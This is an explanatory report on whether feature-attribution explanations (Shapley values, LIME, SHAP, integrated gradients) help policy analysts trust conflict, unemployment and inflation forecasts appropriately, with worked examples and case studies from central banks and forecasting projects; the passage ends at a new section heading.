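# Do explanations of forecasting models give policy analysts justified trust?

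## Policy forecasts, explanations and what counts as justified trust

Governments, central banks and international organisations use statistical and machine-learning models to forecast wars, unemployment, inflation and other events. A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Many such models combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program, so agencies often attach an explanation meant to show why the model produced the forecast, usually by naming the inputs that pushed it up or down. The explanation should help staff make a better decision about how much to rely on the forecast. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this, but far more often with crowd workers than with officials.

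The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University, issues monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. When PRIO (2025) published its forecasts for 2026, it forecast 4,300 battle deaths in Sudan, more than double the figure of a month earlier. A desk officer at a foreign ministry will want to know why the figure rose. The VIEWS team also publishes monthly results on which inputs matter most, such as conflict history or infant mortality, according to *ViEWS*, a 2023 profile of the system by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

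Employment agencies use models to estimate each jobseeker's chance of long-term unemployment, so that they can keep their most expensive help for the people most at risk, according to the OECD's *Statistical profiling in public employment services*. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system in the European Union. A counsellor registering a newly unemployed person saw a rating of low, medium or high risk and the probability behind it, and could keep the rating or replace it. Some counsellors also saw six characteristics of the jobseeker that had driven the score. Sixty-three percent of public employment services reported using AI for this kind of profiling, according to a European Commission release relayed in The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve*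 (2026).

Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used a machine-learning model to forecast inflation since the end of 2022. It uses 60 indicators to produce a central forecast and a range of likely outcomes. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, report that in the second and fourth quarters of 2025 the model's range for core inflation lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and that inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above those projections. This record is short, covering four quarters, and was assessed by the bank's own economists. The model also helps identify causes for concern, which in 2025 were wages and the prices that firms expected to charge. That information is valuable to a central bank in itself, because *Blockwise boosted inflation* (2025), a Bank of England working paper,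 describes separating the sources of inflationary pressure as a central task of monetary policy.

In this report, the ECB economist and the Sudan desk officer are analysts, and the employment counsellor is a caseworker. Each analyst judges an aggregate forecast that recurs every month or quarter, and can check how accurate earlier editions were and compare the forecast with a naive one, such as next month equalling this month. But analysts have few outcomes to learn from, because a monthly series yields only twelve a year and a forecast three years ahead can't be checked for three years. A caseworker sees many people with one score each, and may learn something in conversation that the data lack. The same model can serve both. A World Bank blog post on Greece's employment agency, where over half of jobseekers never meet a counsellor, notes that profiling models can also show policy units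 which groups are likely to stay out of work. But analysts and caseworkers bring different knowledge to the forecast, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single forecast, such as why the model predicted 4,300 deaths in Sudan or rated a particular jobseeker as high risk. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all cases, such as which indicators generally go with high inflation forecasts. Readers can easily confuse the two, but an input that matters a great deal on average may hardly affect a given month's forecast.

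Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model, such as a short scoring formula or a small decision tree, has a structure that a person can follow, so its own workings provide both the local and the global explanation. For a model that nobody can read, developers compute an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. The most common kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the forecast, often using Shapley values, an averaging rule from game theory. Developers can also train a simpler surrogate model to imitate the complex one, or search for a counterfactual, the smallest change in the data that would have produced a different result.

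Interpretable models tend to need a small set of carefully prepared inputs, which is hard to produce from policy data. One mental-health outreach model, for example, combined jail bookings, ambulance dispatches and clinical case files. A post hoc explanation leaves the complex model unchanged but usually only approximates it, which raises the question of faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model does.

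### Five uses, and the missing tests

An explanation needs to do different things for different readers. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, distinguish five uses of explanations, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits. Their running example is a police department's early intervention system, which ranks serving officers by their risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, in the next twelve months. The department then offers counselling, training or a change of duties to as many of the highest-risk officers as it has capacity for.

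Developers debug a model before anyone uses its forecasts. They check which inputs carry the most weight and whether those inputs belong in the model. For example, a police department may rule an incident unjustified long after the event. If the training data include that ruling, the model is trained on information that won't be available when it makes a real forecast. Developers call this leakage, and they can spot it when a case-status code appears near the top of the explanation.

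Senior officials then decide whether to adopt the model, and the explanation should give them grounds for trusting its overall behaviour. Its wording matters because a ranking officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not a statistical composite of arrest codes.

Once the system is running, staff have to decide case by case whether to act. Even when a model of a rare event is useful, most of the cases it flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 5% of homes contain lead hazards, and that 30% of the homes a model flags contain them. Inspectors who follow the model find hazards six times as often as inspectors who pick homes at random, but still find none on 70% of their visits. An explanation that helped them recognise false alarms would save many unnecessary visits.

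Amarasinghe and colleagues treat choosing an intervention as a separate use of explanations. If an officer's score reflects a run of high-stress dispatches, quieter duties may help more than a training course. However, the explanation shows only what the model used and cannot establish what causes incidents. In the fifth use, recourse, the person who was scored may want to dispute wrong data or find out what change would lead to a better decision. That change has to be something the person can do, such as reducing a debt, rather than something impossible, such as becoming ten years younger.

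This scheme only partly fits analysts who work with recurring forecasts, because Amarasinghe and colleagues confine themselves to decisions about particular people, schools or buildings. The question of whether to act on a prediction carries over best. An economist weighing this quarter's inflation range faces the same problem as the lead inspector, but has far fewer cases to learn from. Debugging and adoption also carry over, but recourse hardly does, because nobody appeals against an inflation forecast.

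The evidence was poor for all five uses. Amarasinghe and colleagues reserved their top rating for methods that had improved the results of professionals doing their own job, on a real task with real data, in a study that isolated the effect of the explanation. No study they found met that standard, though one came close. In that study, anaesthetists detected the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than with the patient data alone. But the researchers never tested the model without explanations, so the forecast itself may account for the whole gain. In another study, three professional fraud analysts reviewed card transactions, and the researchers attributed an increase in accuracy to explanations. Half of those transactions were fraudulent, against a true rate of about 15%, and mistakes counted equally whatever the item's price.

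Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had already rerun that fraud study with the same analysts. They restored the true fraud rate, scored decisions by the money lost, and added conditions in which the analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations. The original study had found a benefit from explanations, but the rerun found no evidence that any of three popular methods improved on what the analysts could do with just the data and the model's score. The rerun involved few analysts at one online merchant, so it cannot establish whether explanations help in fraud detection, let alone in policy. Still, the reversal is a good reason to distrust a favourable result from a simplified task.

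Field evidence from public officials has since appeared, including an experiment with the employment counsellors that Wan and colleagues describe, but it is still scarce. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Most were published between 2023 and 2025, and the participants in 20 of them were lay people or crowd workers.

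### Trust, reliance and the difference that justification makes

Trust is a person's belief that a model can be depended on, and reliance is what the person does with the forecast. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) makes the usual distinction, treating trust as a perception that people report on a scale and reliance as behaviour that a researcher can observe. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but they need not. An official who has little trust in a model may follow it because her office requires her to, while a colleague who reports great confidence in it may override it every week.

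Over-reliance means following a forecast that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the right forecasts and rejecting the wrong ones. Because these definitions classify each decision by its outcome, they count some sensible uses of probabilistic forecasts as over-reliance. An analyst who acts on well-founded 70% forecasts, for example, will be wrong about three times in ten. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are therefore much more informative over many forecasts than for a single one.

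*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal definition of justified, or warranted, trust. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, so that a change in that trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose somebody made the ECB model worse without telling the economists. If their confidence fell, their earlier confidence had depended on the model's quality. If it stayed the same because the charts looked as professional as before, it had been unwarranted all along, even in the years when the model was good and nobody came to harm. Distrust is likewise warranted when it results from the model's actual failings.

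On this account, we can't tell whether a rise in trust is good or bad without knowing what caused it. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) concludes that designers should build something useful and measure its usefulness instead of trying to maximise trust. Trust can then follow from experience.

Justified trust also depends on what people are trusting the model to do. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle describes the algorithm that assigned British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It gave most weight to each school's past results, which lowered the grades of the best pupils at weak schools, but it did not apply this adjustment to small classes, which are common in private schools. The government's aim of preventing grade inflation, which it had not stated publicly beforehand, conflicted with fairness to individual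 pupils. Coyle argues that no explanation of a model can resolve a conflict between a policy's aims. This matters less for a forecast of inflation or battle deaths, where everyone can agree on what would count as accurate, but such conflicts can arise there too once a ministry ties spending to the forecast.

### How researchers measure it

The easiest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. Participants rate their trust in the model, their confidence in their own decisions, or how useful they found the explanation. These ratings record impressions and are poor predictors of performance. The fraud researchers cite several experiments that show this, including one in which explanations led people to trust biased models. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise a further objection, taken from Jacovi's group, that people who answer questions about a toy task risk nothing by trusting the model, so their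 response hardly counts as trust.

Behaviour is better evidence. The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, which is how often a person's final decision matches the model's. Another is the switch rate, which is how often a person changes an initial decision after seeing the model's advice. Each measure appeared in eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Neither accounts for whether the advice was correct, so a person who follows good and bad forecasts alike can score very high. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance fix this by counting decisions on correct and incorrect forecasts separately.

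If an analyst already expected violence to rise and the model forecasts a rise, her agreement doesn't show whether she relied on the model, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Most experiments therefore record a person's own judgement before showing the advice, and some then look only at cases where the two disagree. Those experiments can measure how often people switch when they began wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their answer when they began right and the model was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always followed the model would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design with one more stage, which shows the prediction before the explanation so that researchers can separate their effects.

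Most of these measures are designed for forecasts that are either right or wrong, but analysts usually work with quantities. Weight of advice suits quantities better because it measures how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the model's. An economist who expects inflation of 2.0%, sees a model forecast of 2.4% and settles on 2.3% has moved three quarters of the way. Whether she should have moved that far depends on the model's record and her own.

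Researchers also give participants the inputs and an explanation, then ask them to predict what the model will do. This is a reasonable test. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) say that trust in language models rests on being able to forecast how they will behave on future inputs, and that people value explanations because they help with this. But someone can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. An economist may know that higher wages will raise the model's inflation forecast but not whether inflation will rise. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment on the nutritional content of meals in which neither people's success at predicting the model nor their opinions of the explanations were a reliable guide to how they did on the actual decisions.

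### One hundred forecasts

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A model forecasts whether each of 100 districts will see political violence next month, and 80 of its forecasts are right. An analyst accepts or rejects each one. Rejecting a forecast means making the opposite call, so her call is correct when she accepts a right forecast or rejects a wrong one.

The model initially gets 80 of 100 forecasts right. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 75% of the right forecasts and 40% of the wrong ones, so she correctly accepts 60 and correctly rejects 12, for 72 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right forecasts and 80% of the wrong ones, so she correctly accepts 72 and correctly rejects 4, for 76 correct decisions. The table also shows the results if the model worsens to 50 right in 100 while her acceptance rates stay the same. Fractional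 counts in the table are averages.

| | 80 right, no explanations | 80 right, explanations | 50 right, no explanations | 50 right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right forecasts accepted | 60 | 72 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Wrong forecasts accepted | 8 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
| All forecasts accepted | 68 | 88 | 57.5 | 85 |
| Correct calls | 72 | 76 | 67.5 | 55 |

While the model is good, the explanations raise the analyst's acceptances from 68 to 88 and her correct calls from 72 to 76, but they make her much worse at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10. She makes 12 more correct calls on the right forecasts and 8 fewer on the wrong ones, a net gain only because there are four times as many right forecasts. She would have made 80 correct calls by accepting every forecast without reading it.

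When the model worsens, the same habits lead her to make 12.5 fewer correct calls with explanations than without them. If *n* of the 100 forecasts are right, she makes 60 + 0.15*n* correct calls without explanations and 20 + 0.70*n* with them. The two totals are equal when *n* is about 73, and explanations raise her score above that level and lower it below. Her score varies more with the model's accuracy when she has explanations because she follows the model more often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that, in general, the more often people follow a model, the closer their joint accuracy comes to the model's own.

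The 30-point fall in the model's accuracy, from 80% to 50%, is also the kind of change that Jacovi and colleagues have in mind. Without explanations, the analyst's overall acceptance drops by 10.5 points, a weak but visible response. With explanations, it drops by only 3 points. Explanations made her more willing to follow the model, but this increase barely depended on the model's quality, even when it was raising her score.

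*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating how often a person follows the model from how well she distinguishes the cases. The example supports that advice, because a single number can mislead in either direction. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the model's accuracy. That sign flags the analyst with explanations, who accepts 88 of 100 forecasts from a model that is right 80 times. It would also flag a newcomer who knows nothing about the districts and accepts all 100, even though that is the best she can do.

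With forecasts for 100 districts a month, an agency could detect the change in the analyst's judgement fairly soon. It would be harder to detect with a single monthly series. At 80% accuracy, a single series produces two or three wrong forecasts a year, so accepting 80% of them rather than 40% means accepting only about one more wrong forecast a year.

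## How a forecast is divided among its inputs

A feature attribution, the most common kind of post hoc explanation, uses a rule to divide credit for a forecast among the model's inputs. An analyst may see the result as a bar chart, with bars to the right for inputs that raised the forecast and bars to the left for inputs that lowered it, or as a paragraph that a language model has written from the same numbers. Developers have several rules to choose from, so the bars are not measurements, although they look like them.

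### The Shapley value in a hunger forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the risk that a district will face a hunger crisis next season. Its average forecast across all the districts and years in its data is 20%. For one district it forecasts 70%, using two inputs, a rainfall deficit and a rise in food prices. To divide the 50-point difference between the two inputs, a developer works out what the model would forecast from each one alone. The forecast is 30% with only the rainfall deficit and 40% with only the price rise.

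Rainfall's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If rainfall is added first, it raises the forecast from 20% to 30%, and prices then add 40 points. If prices are added first, they add 20 points and rainfall then adds 30. Neither order is better justified, so the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Rainfall's share is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and the share for prices is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. The shares add up to 50 points, which is the forecast of 70% minus the average of 20%.

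The general formula for the contribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs and *n* is the number of inputs. *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the model's average forecast when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the square bracket is the change in that average when *i* is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

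The contributions have to add up. In any single order, the inputs move the forecast step by step from *v*(∅), the average with nothing known, to *v*(*N*), the actual forecast. The steps in every order therefore sum to the same total, and so do their averages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

An attribution therefore accounts for the difference between a forecast and an average, and that average depends on which records the developer uses as background data. If she used only drought years, the average might be 45% instead of 20%. The contributions would then sum to 25 points, and rainfall could look unimportant in a district that has had hardly any. In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Joseph (2022) recommend background data that represent either all the model's training data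 or a deliberately chosen comparison group.

The Shapley values in the hunger example also do not show the interaction between rainfall and prices separately. Rainfall alone adds 10 points and prices alone add 20, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points arise only when drought and expensive food coincide. The Shapley value gives half of these points to each input, raising rainfall's share from 10 to 20 and prices' share from 20 to 30. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) sets out the general rule that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved.

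Nobody can recover the interaction from the two bars once it has been split between them. A second model, in which rainfall always adds 20 points and prices always add 30, would produce the same chart. But averaging the price information back out would lower the first model's forecast by 40 points and the second's by 30. An official considering a food subsidy would want to know which model she had. She would then need to ask whether prices cause hunger, which no attribution can establish. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, in which each input has its own separate effect, on the same data as a check. If it is as accurate as the complex model, attributions for that dataset are generally safe to use. If it is much less accurate, the bars probably include interactions that the chart doesn't show.

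People usually justify Shapley values with a proof. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that they are the only way of dividing up a forecast that meets three conditions: the contributions must sum correctly, an absent input must receive nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before. But the proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and there is more than one way to compute it.

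Most models can't run with an input missing, so the developer has to fill the gap. If food prices are missing, she could insert a single reference value, such as the price in a normal year. She could also average the model's forecasts over the prices in all her records, or only over those from records with similar rainfall. Where drought drives up food prices, using all records makes the model process combinations of severe drought and cheap food that hardly ever occur. Using similar records avoids this but attributes some of the effect of prices to rainfall. The proof doesn't determine which method to use, and the choice can change the bars.

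### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Ten inputs form 1,024 groups, and the 60 indicators in the ECB's inflation model form more than a billion billion. Developers therefore either approximate the values or use the model's structure to reduce the computation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that can be used without knowing the model's structure. For the hunger forecast, LIME would generate many variations on the district's record, with a little more rain or slightly cheaper food, and run the model on each. It would then fit a simple equation, usually linear, to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the real record. The equation's coefficients are the attributions. They describe how the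 forecast responds to changes near the district's present situation, and they needn't sum to 50. Suppose food prices have tripled, but the forecast stops rising once they have doubled. LIME may then give prices a coefficient close to zero, although they account for much of the 70%.

Readers also need to know which units an explanation uses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that developers can fit LIME's equation to probabilities or to log-odds, a rescaling of probability that has no upper or lower limit. On the log-odds scale, a coefficient of 0.5 adds about 9 percentage points to a forecast of 70% but only 3 to a forecast of 5%. A reader who mistakes the coefficient for percentage points will misjudge its effect on both forecasts.

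SHAP is the family of methods that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear equation, as LIME does. It includes or removes groups of inputs, whereas LIME changes their values slightly, and its weights are chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. It usually uses a sample of groups. In Buckmann and Joseph's ten-input models, 100 sampled groups gave almost the same values as 2,000.

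Many forecasting models consist of decision trees, which sort each record through a series of yes-or-no splits. A random forest averages many trees, while gradient boosting builds them in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. An analyst can explain a single tree's forecast by following the record's path, but this is impractical with hundreds of trees. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that simple contribution scores are likely to be biased, and that sampling methods are slow and give varying answers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a faster method, now usually called Tree SHAP, which computes SHAP values exactly from the trees. Buckmann and Joseph needed 70 seconds to explain 359 gradient-boosting forecasts with the kernel method and under two seconds with Tree SHAP, and the two methods gave very similar values.

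For neural networks, developers can use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. A gradient at the final forecast has the same weakness as LIME, since it can be zero where the forecast has levelled off. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, gets round this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline record *x′* to the actual record *x*:

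$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual record. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps bring it within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). The attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the model's output at the baseline.

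In the hunger example, let *r* and *p* stand for rainfall deficit and food prices, each running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the district's actual value, and let the forecast be 20 + 10*r* + 20*p* + 20*rp*. This gives the same four forecasts as before, 20, 30, 40 and 70. Along the straight line, the gradient for rainfall rises from 10 to 30 and averages 20, and the gradient for prices rises from 20 to 40 and averages 30, so integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley values. If the last term is 20*r*²*p* instead, the four forecasts and the Shapley values stay the same, but integrated gradients gives rainfall 23.3 points and prices 26.7. Both methods divide the same 50-point rise, and nothing about the forecast shows which division is right. Integrated gradients also has uniqueness proofs, but other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations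 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then supplied new proofs.

The baseline matters as much for integrated gradients as the background data do for SHAP. Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics*, applied integrated gradients to a neural network they built with the Italian foreign ministry to forecast conflict deaths over twelve weeks. The network's inputs were weekly counts of events such as armed clashes and air strikes. With a baseline of zero, a week without clashes would receive no attribution, because the factor (*x_i* − *x′_i*) would be zero. The team thought that quiet weeks might carry information, so they used average counts as the baseline.

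All of these methods explain one forecast at a time. To get a global ranking of inputs, developers compute local attributions for many forecasts and average their absolute values. If they kept the signs, an input that adds 20 points in one district and subtracts 20 in another would average zero. But the ranking doesn't show the direction or timing of an input's effect.

### Lags, horizons and last month's forecast

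Forecasting models often include the same indicator at several points in time, such as this month's value and last month's. These lagged inputs carry much of the same information, which distorts how credit is divided. Suppose the hunger model uses food prices for this month and last month, and either one contains all the price information the model can use. The forecast is still 70%, but each price series now receives 13.3 points and rainfall receives 23.3, so rainfall moves to the top of the chart even though nothing has changed in the district.

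Adding the two price bars together gives 26.7 points, which is closer to the original 30 but still short of it. To get back to 30, the developer has to combine the two series before the calculation, so that they enter or leave every group together. Buckmann and Joseph describe this option, which treats sets of inputs as "super-variables", mainly as a way to save computing time. With lagged data, it also keeps the result from depending on how many copies of an indicator the model contains. The example assumes that the developer fills gaps from similar records. If she averages over all records instead, the split between the months depends on which series the model learned to use in training, and that may be close to arbitrary.

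Macis and colleagues trained their network on 48-week windows of data, then totalled the attributions for each event type across the weeks and for each week across the event types. Some event types mattered consistently from country to country. Recent weeks mattered only slightly more than distant ones, which the team took as a sign that the network treats its inputs coherently over time. The attributions could equally be spread out because weekly counts from a long-running conflict are so alike. The team planned tests with policymakers but had not yet run any.

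Totals can also hide lags that have opposite effects. When Buckmann and Joseph gave their unemployment model values from one, two, three and four years earlier, the one-year and two-year lags of industrial production had opposite effects, as did those of share prices. They interpret the older lag as a correction to the newer one. An analyst who saw only the total would miss this correction, and one who saw only the two-year bar might conclude that strong production leads to unemployment. The extra lags lowered the average error from 0.56 to 0.52 percentage points, and Buckmann and Joseph leave users to decide whether this gain justifies a more complicated explanation.

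Attributions also change with the forecast horizon, because Buckmann and Joseph train a separate model for each one. A forecast for next month and one for next year therefore come from models fitted to different relationships. Up to six months ahead, a benchmark that used only past unemployment did about as well as machine learning. Two years ahead, its average error was 0.79 points, against 0.62 for a random forest, which suggests that the other indicators matter much more at that range. So share prices could contribute little to a one-month forecast and dominate a one-year forecast without the two explanations conflicting.

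Analysts, like the desk officer looking at Sudan, probably ask most often why the forecast has changed since last month. A standard attribution instead explains how the forecast differs from the average forecast. If the model and background data have stayed the same, the analyst can subtract last month's attributions from this month's. Suppose the hunger forecast was 55% a month ago, with 18 points from rainfall and 17 from prices, and is now 70%, with 20 from rainfall and 30 from prices. Prices account for 13 of the 15 points of increase. If the agency retrained the model in the meantime, though, the differences combine the effects of changes in the district's data with those of changes in the model. To separate them, she would need to run last month's data through the new model.

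### The Bank of England workflow

Buckmann and Joseph give the fullest account of how a policy institution might routinely use these tools. They propose three steps: compare the models, work out which inputs matter, and test whether those inputs track the outcome. They also label most of their charts and tables by audience, from analysts to decision makers.

Their case study uses monthly data from 1959 to 2019 to forecast the change in the US unemployment rate one year ahead. They picked nine indicators from a large public database, each representing a different part of the economy, and added past changes in unemployment as a tenth input. They tested the models on the 359 months from January 1990 to November 2019, training only on earlier data. They used revised figures rather than those available at the time, but a separate test with the original figures gave similar results.

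The first step is to check whether machine learning forecasts well enough to be worth explaining. Gradient boosting had an average error of 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.64 for a penalised linear regression using the same inputs and 0.61 for a benchmark based only on the latest change in unemployment. Most of the advantage came after September 2008, when the errors were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.81 respectively. The gain over the benchmark is modest, and it is statistically fragile because successive twelve-month changes overlap by eleven months. A test in the paper that allows for the twelve-month horizon showed no significant difference between the random forest and a similar benchmark.

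In the second step, the researchers computed Shapley values, which attribute each forecast to its inputs. Four inputs (industrial production, share prices, consumption and past unemployment) made up about three quarters of the total attribution. Plotting each input against its Shapley values showed what the models had learned. A large fall in share prices raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while a large gain lowered it only a little. A moderate rise in unemployment pointed to further rises, but a very large one made them less likely. Four different kinds of machine-learning model learned similar curves, which the researchers take as evidence that the curves are meaningful.

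The paper tested a suspicion that the curve for unemployment had to do with recessions by adding a recession indicator and using a variant of the Shapley value that reports interactions separately instead of sharing them out. During recessions, a large past rise in unemployment lowered the forecast for the following year by an extra amount. Adding the indicator cut the error only from 0.559 to 0.554, so the model had apparently already picked up most of this pattern, though the ordinary attributions had not shown it.

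A Shapley value measures how far an input moves the forecast, not whether the move makes the forecast more accurate. To check accuracy, the third step regresses actual unemployment changes on the attributions, with one coefficient for each input. A coefficient of 1 means that the input's attributions match the outcome in size. A coefficient above 1 means that the model gives the input too little weight, and one between 0 and 1 means that it gives the input too much. If the data can't rule out a coefficient of zero or less, there is no good evidence that the input's contributions follow unemployment. The results for gradient boosting were as follows.

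| Input | Share of attributions | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | 1.13 | <0.001 |
| Share prices (S&P 500) | 19.1% | 0.94 | <0.001 |
| Consumption | 17.7% | 1.10 | <0.001 |
| Past unemployment | 17.5% | 1.44 | <0.001 |
| Business loans | 6.6% | 3.09 | <0.001 |
| Three-month Treasury bill | 6.2% | 4.27 | <0.001 |
| Personal income | 4.0% | −0.39 | 0.68 |
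| Oil price | 3.5% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Consumer prices | 2.1% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Money supply | 1.6% | −8.47 | 1.00 |

The six inputs with the largest shares pass the test, and the other four, including oil prices, fail. If oil prices had a long bar one month, an analyst could accurately write in a briefing that "the model raised its forecast because of oil", but thirty years of forecasts give no good reason to think that the model's response to oil tracks unemployment. The test covers the whole period, so it can't show whether any single month's bars are reliable.

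Attributions are also least stable for single months. Training a complex model involves some randomness. When gradient boosting was trained ten times with different random seeds, the overall shares barely changed, but the attributions for individual months sometimes differed substantially between versions. The paper recommends averaging several versions. An agency that trains one model and publishes its attributions each month is showing its analysts results that could have been substantially different with another seed.

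The workflow also depends on keeping the number of inputs small. When Buckmann and Joseph used all 97 complete series in the database, the best model was at most marginally more accurate, and the explanations got much worse. Accounting for 80% of the variation in forecasts took 39 inputs for the random forest and 53 for another model, and different models no longer learned similar curves. Compressing the 97 series into two statistical composites lowered the error to 0.52, but each composite mixed so many series that neither had a simple economic meaning. Buckmann and Joseph conclude that a few inputs chosen by experts offer the best compromise. This choice gives up some accuracy, and their evidence for it comes from one target in one country.

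### Payments data in the 2020 slump

In *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning*, Bank of Canada economists Chapman and Desai (2022) applied SHAP to a problem where speed matters more. Canada publishes monthly GDP six to eight weeks after the month ends, but records of cheques, debit-card purchases and bank transfers are available immediately. Chapman and Desai used these records for nowcasting, or estimating the current state of the economy before the official figures come out. They combined 18 payment series with standard indicators and tested the models on the 24 months of 2019 and 2020.

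Gradient boosting with payments data reduced the typical error in GDP growth by 39%, from 3.97 to 2.43 percentage points, when the estimate was made on the first day after the month in question. The reduction was 19% a month earlier, when only the previous month's payments were available, and 23% a month later, when more official data had come in. Ten of the 24 test months fell in the pandemic, and even the 39% improvement was significant only at the 10% level. The economists had also designed their tuning procedure to include months from the 2008 crisis, knowing that the test period contained another crisis, which a forecaster in January 2020 would not have known.

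Across the whole period, the most influential input was the value of cheques and other paper payments, which moved the GDP estimate by 0.6 points on average, followed by past GDP. During the pandemic, paper payments became much more important and past GDP lost most of its influence, as one would expect when the latest official figure no longer reflects current conditions. The monthly charts show that most payment series pushed the estimate up in February 2020, most pushed it down in March, and every input pushed it down in April.

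Chapman and Desai suggest using these charts to spot a crisis as it happens, but they trained the model they explain on all the data up to December 2020. The model behind the April 2020 chart had therefore learned from that month and the months after it. An analyst at the time would have had a model trained on only one earlier crisis, which differed in some respects. Government direct deposits, for example, fell in 2008 but surged in 2020 as emergency benefits went out. The charts are good evidence of what the finished model learned about the slump, but they can't show what an analyst would have seen during it.

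### What an analyst can check

Data errors are the easiest problem to catch. In 2012 Canada moved government direct deposits into a separate payment stream, and the stream that had carried them dropped sharply. Chapman and Desai knew about the change and merged the two streams. If they had missed it, the model could have treated a bookkeeping change as a collapse in incomes. The clue would have been a long negative bar for that stream in a month when the others looked normal. To investigate a bar like that, the analyst needs to see the input's value next to it, and ideally the input's recent history.

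She can also look for a driver that makes no sense or works in the wrong direction. In Buckmann and Joseph's linear model, for example, past unemployment had no predictive value up to 2008. After the financial crisis, the model began to predict further rises when unemployment rose, because in that one episode unemployment had been at least one point higher than a year earlier for 23 months in a row. She can see this change by comparing the curves from models trained up to different dates. A single month's chart would only have shown unemployment as a plausible-looking driver.

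Comparing different kinds of model is useful for the same reason. If three models have learned that the effect of share prices levels off and a fourth has learned a straight line, the fourth may need retuning. The explanations themselves can also be tested numerically. Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, propose measures of consistency, stability and faithfulness for forecasts of quantities, since earlier measures mostly applied to models that sort cases into categories. They first check the model's accuracy, reasoning that more accurate models are likely to yield better explanations.

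Confirming that the bars add up is useful only as a check on the software. The gradient-boosting and linear models that Buckmann and Joseph plotted both underestimated the rise in unemployment during the financial crisis, yet the Shapley values for those forecasts would have summed correctly in every month of the crisis.

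## Simplified copies of a model and models built to be readable

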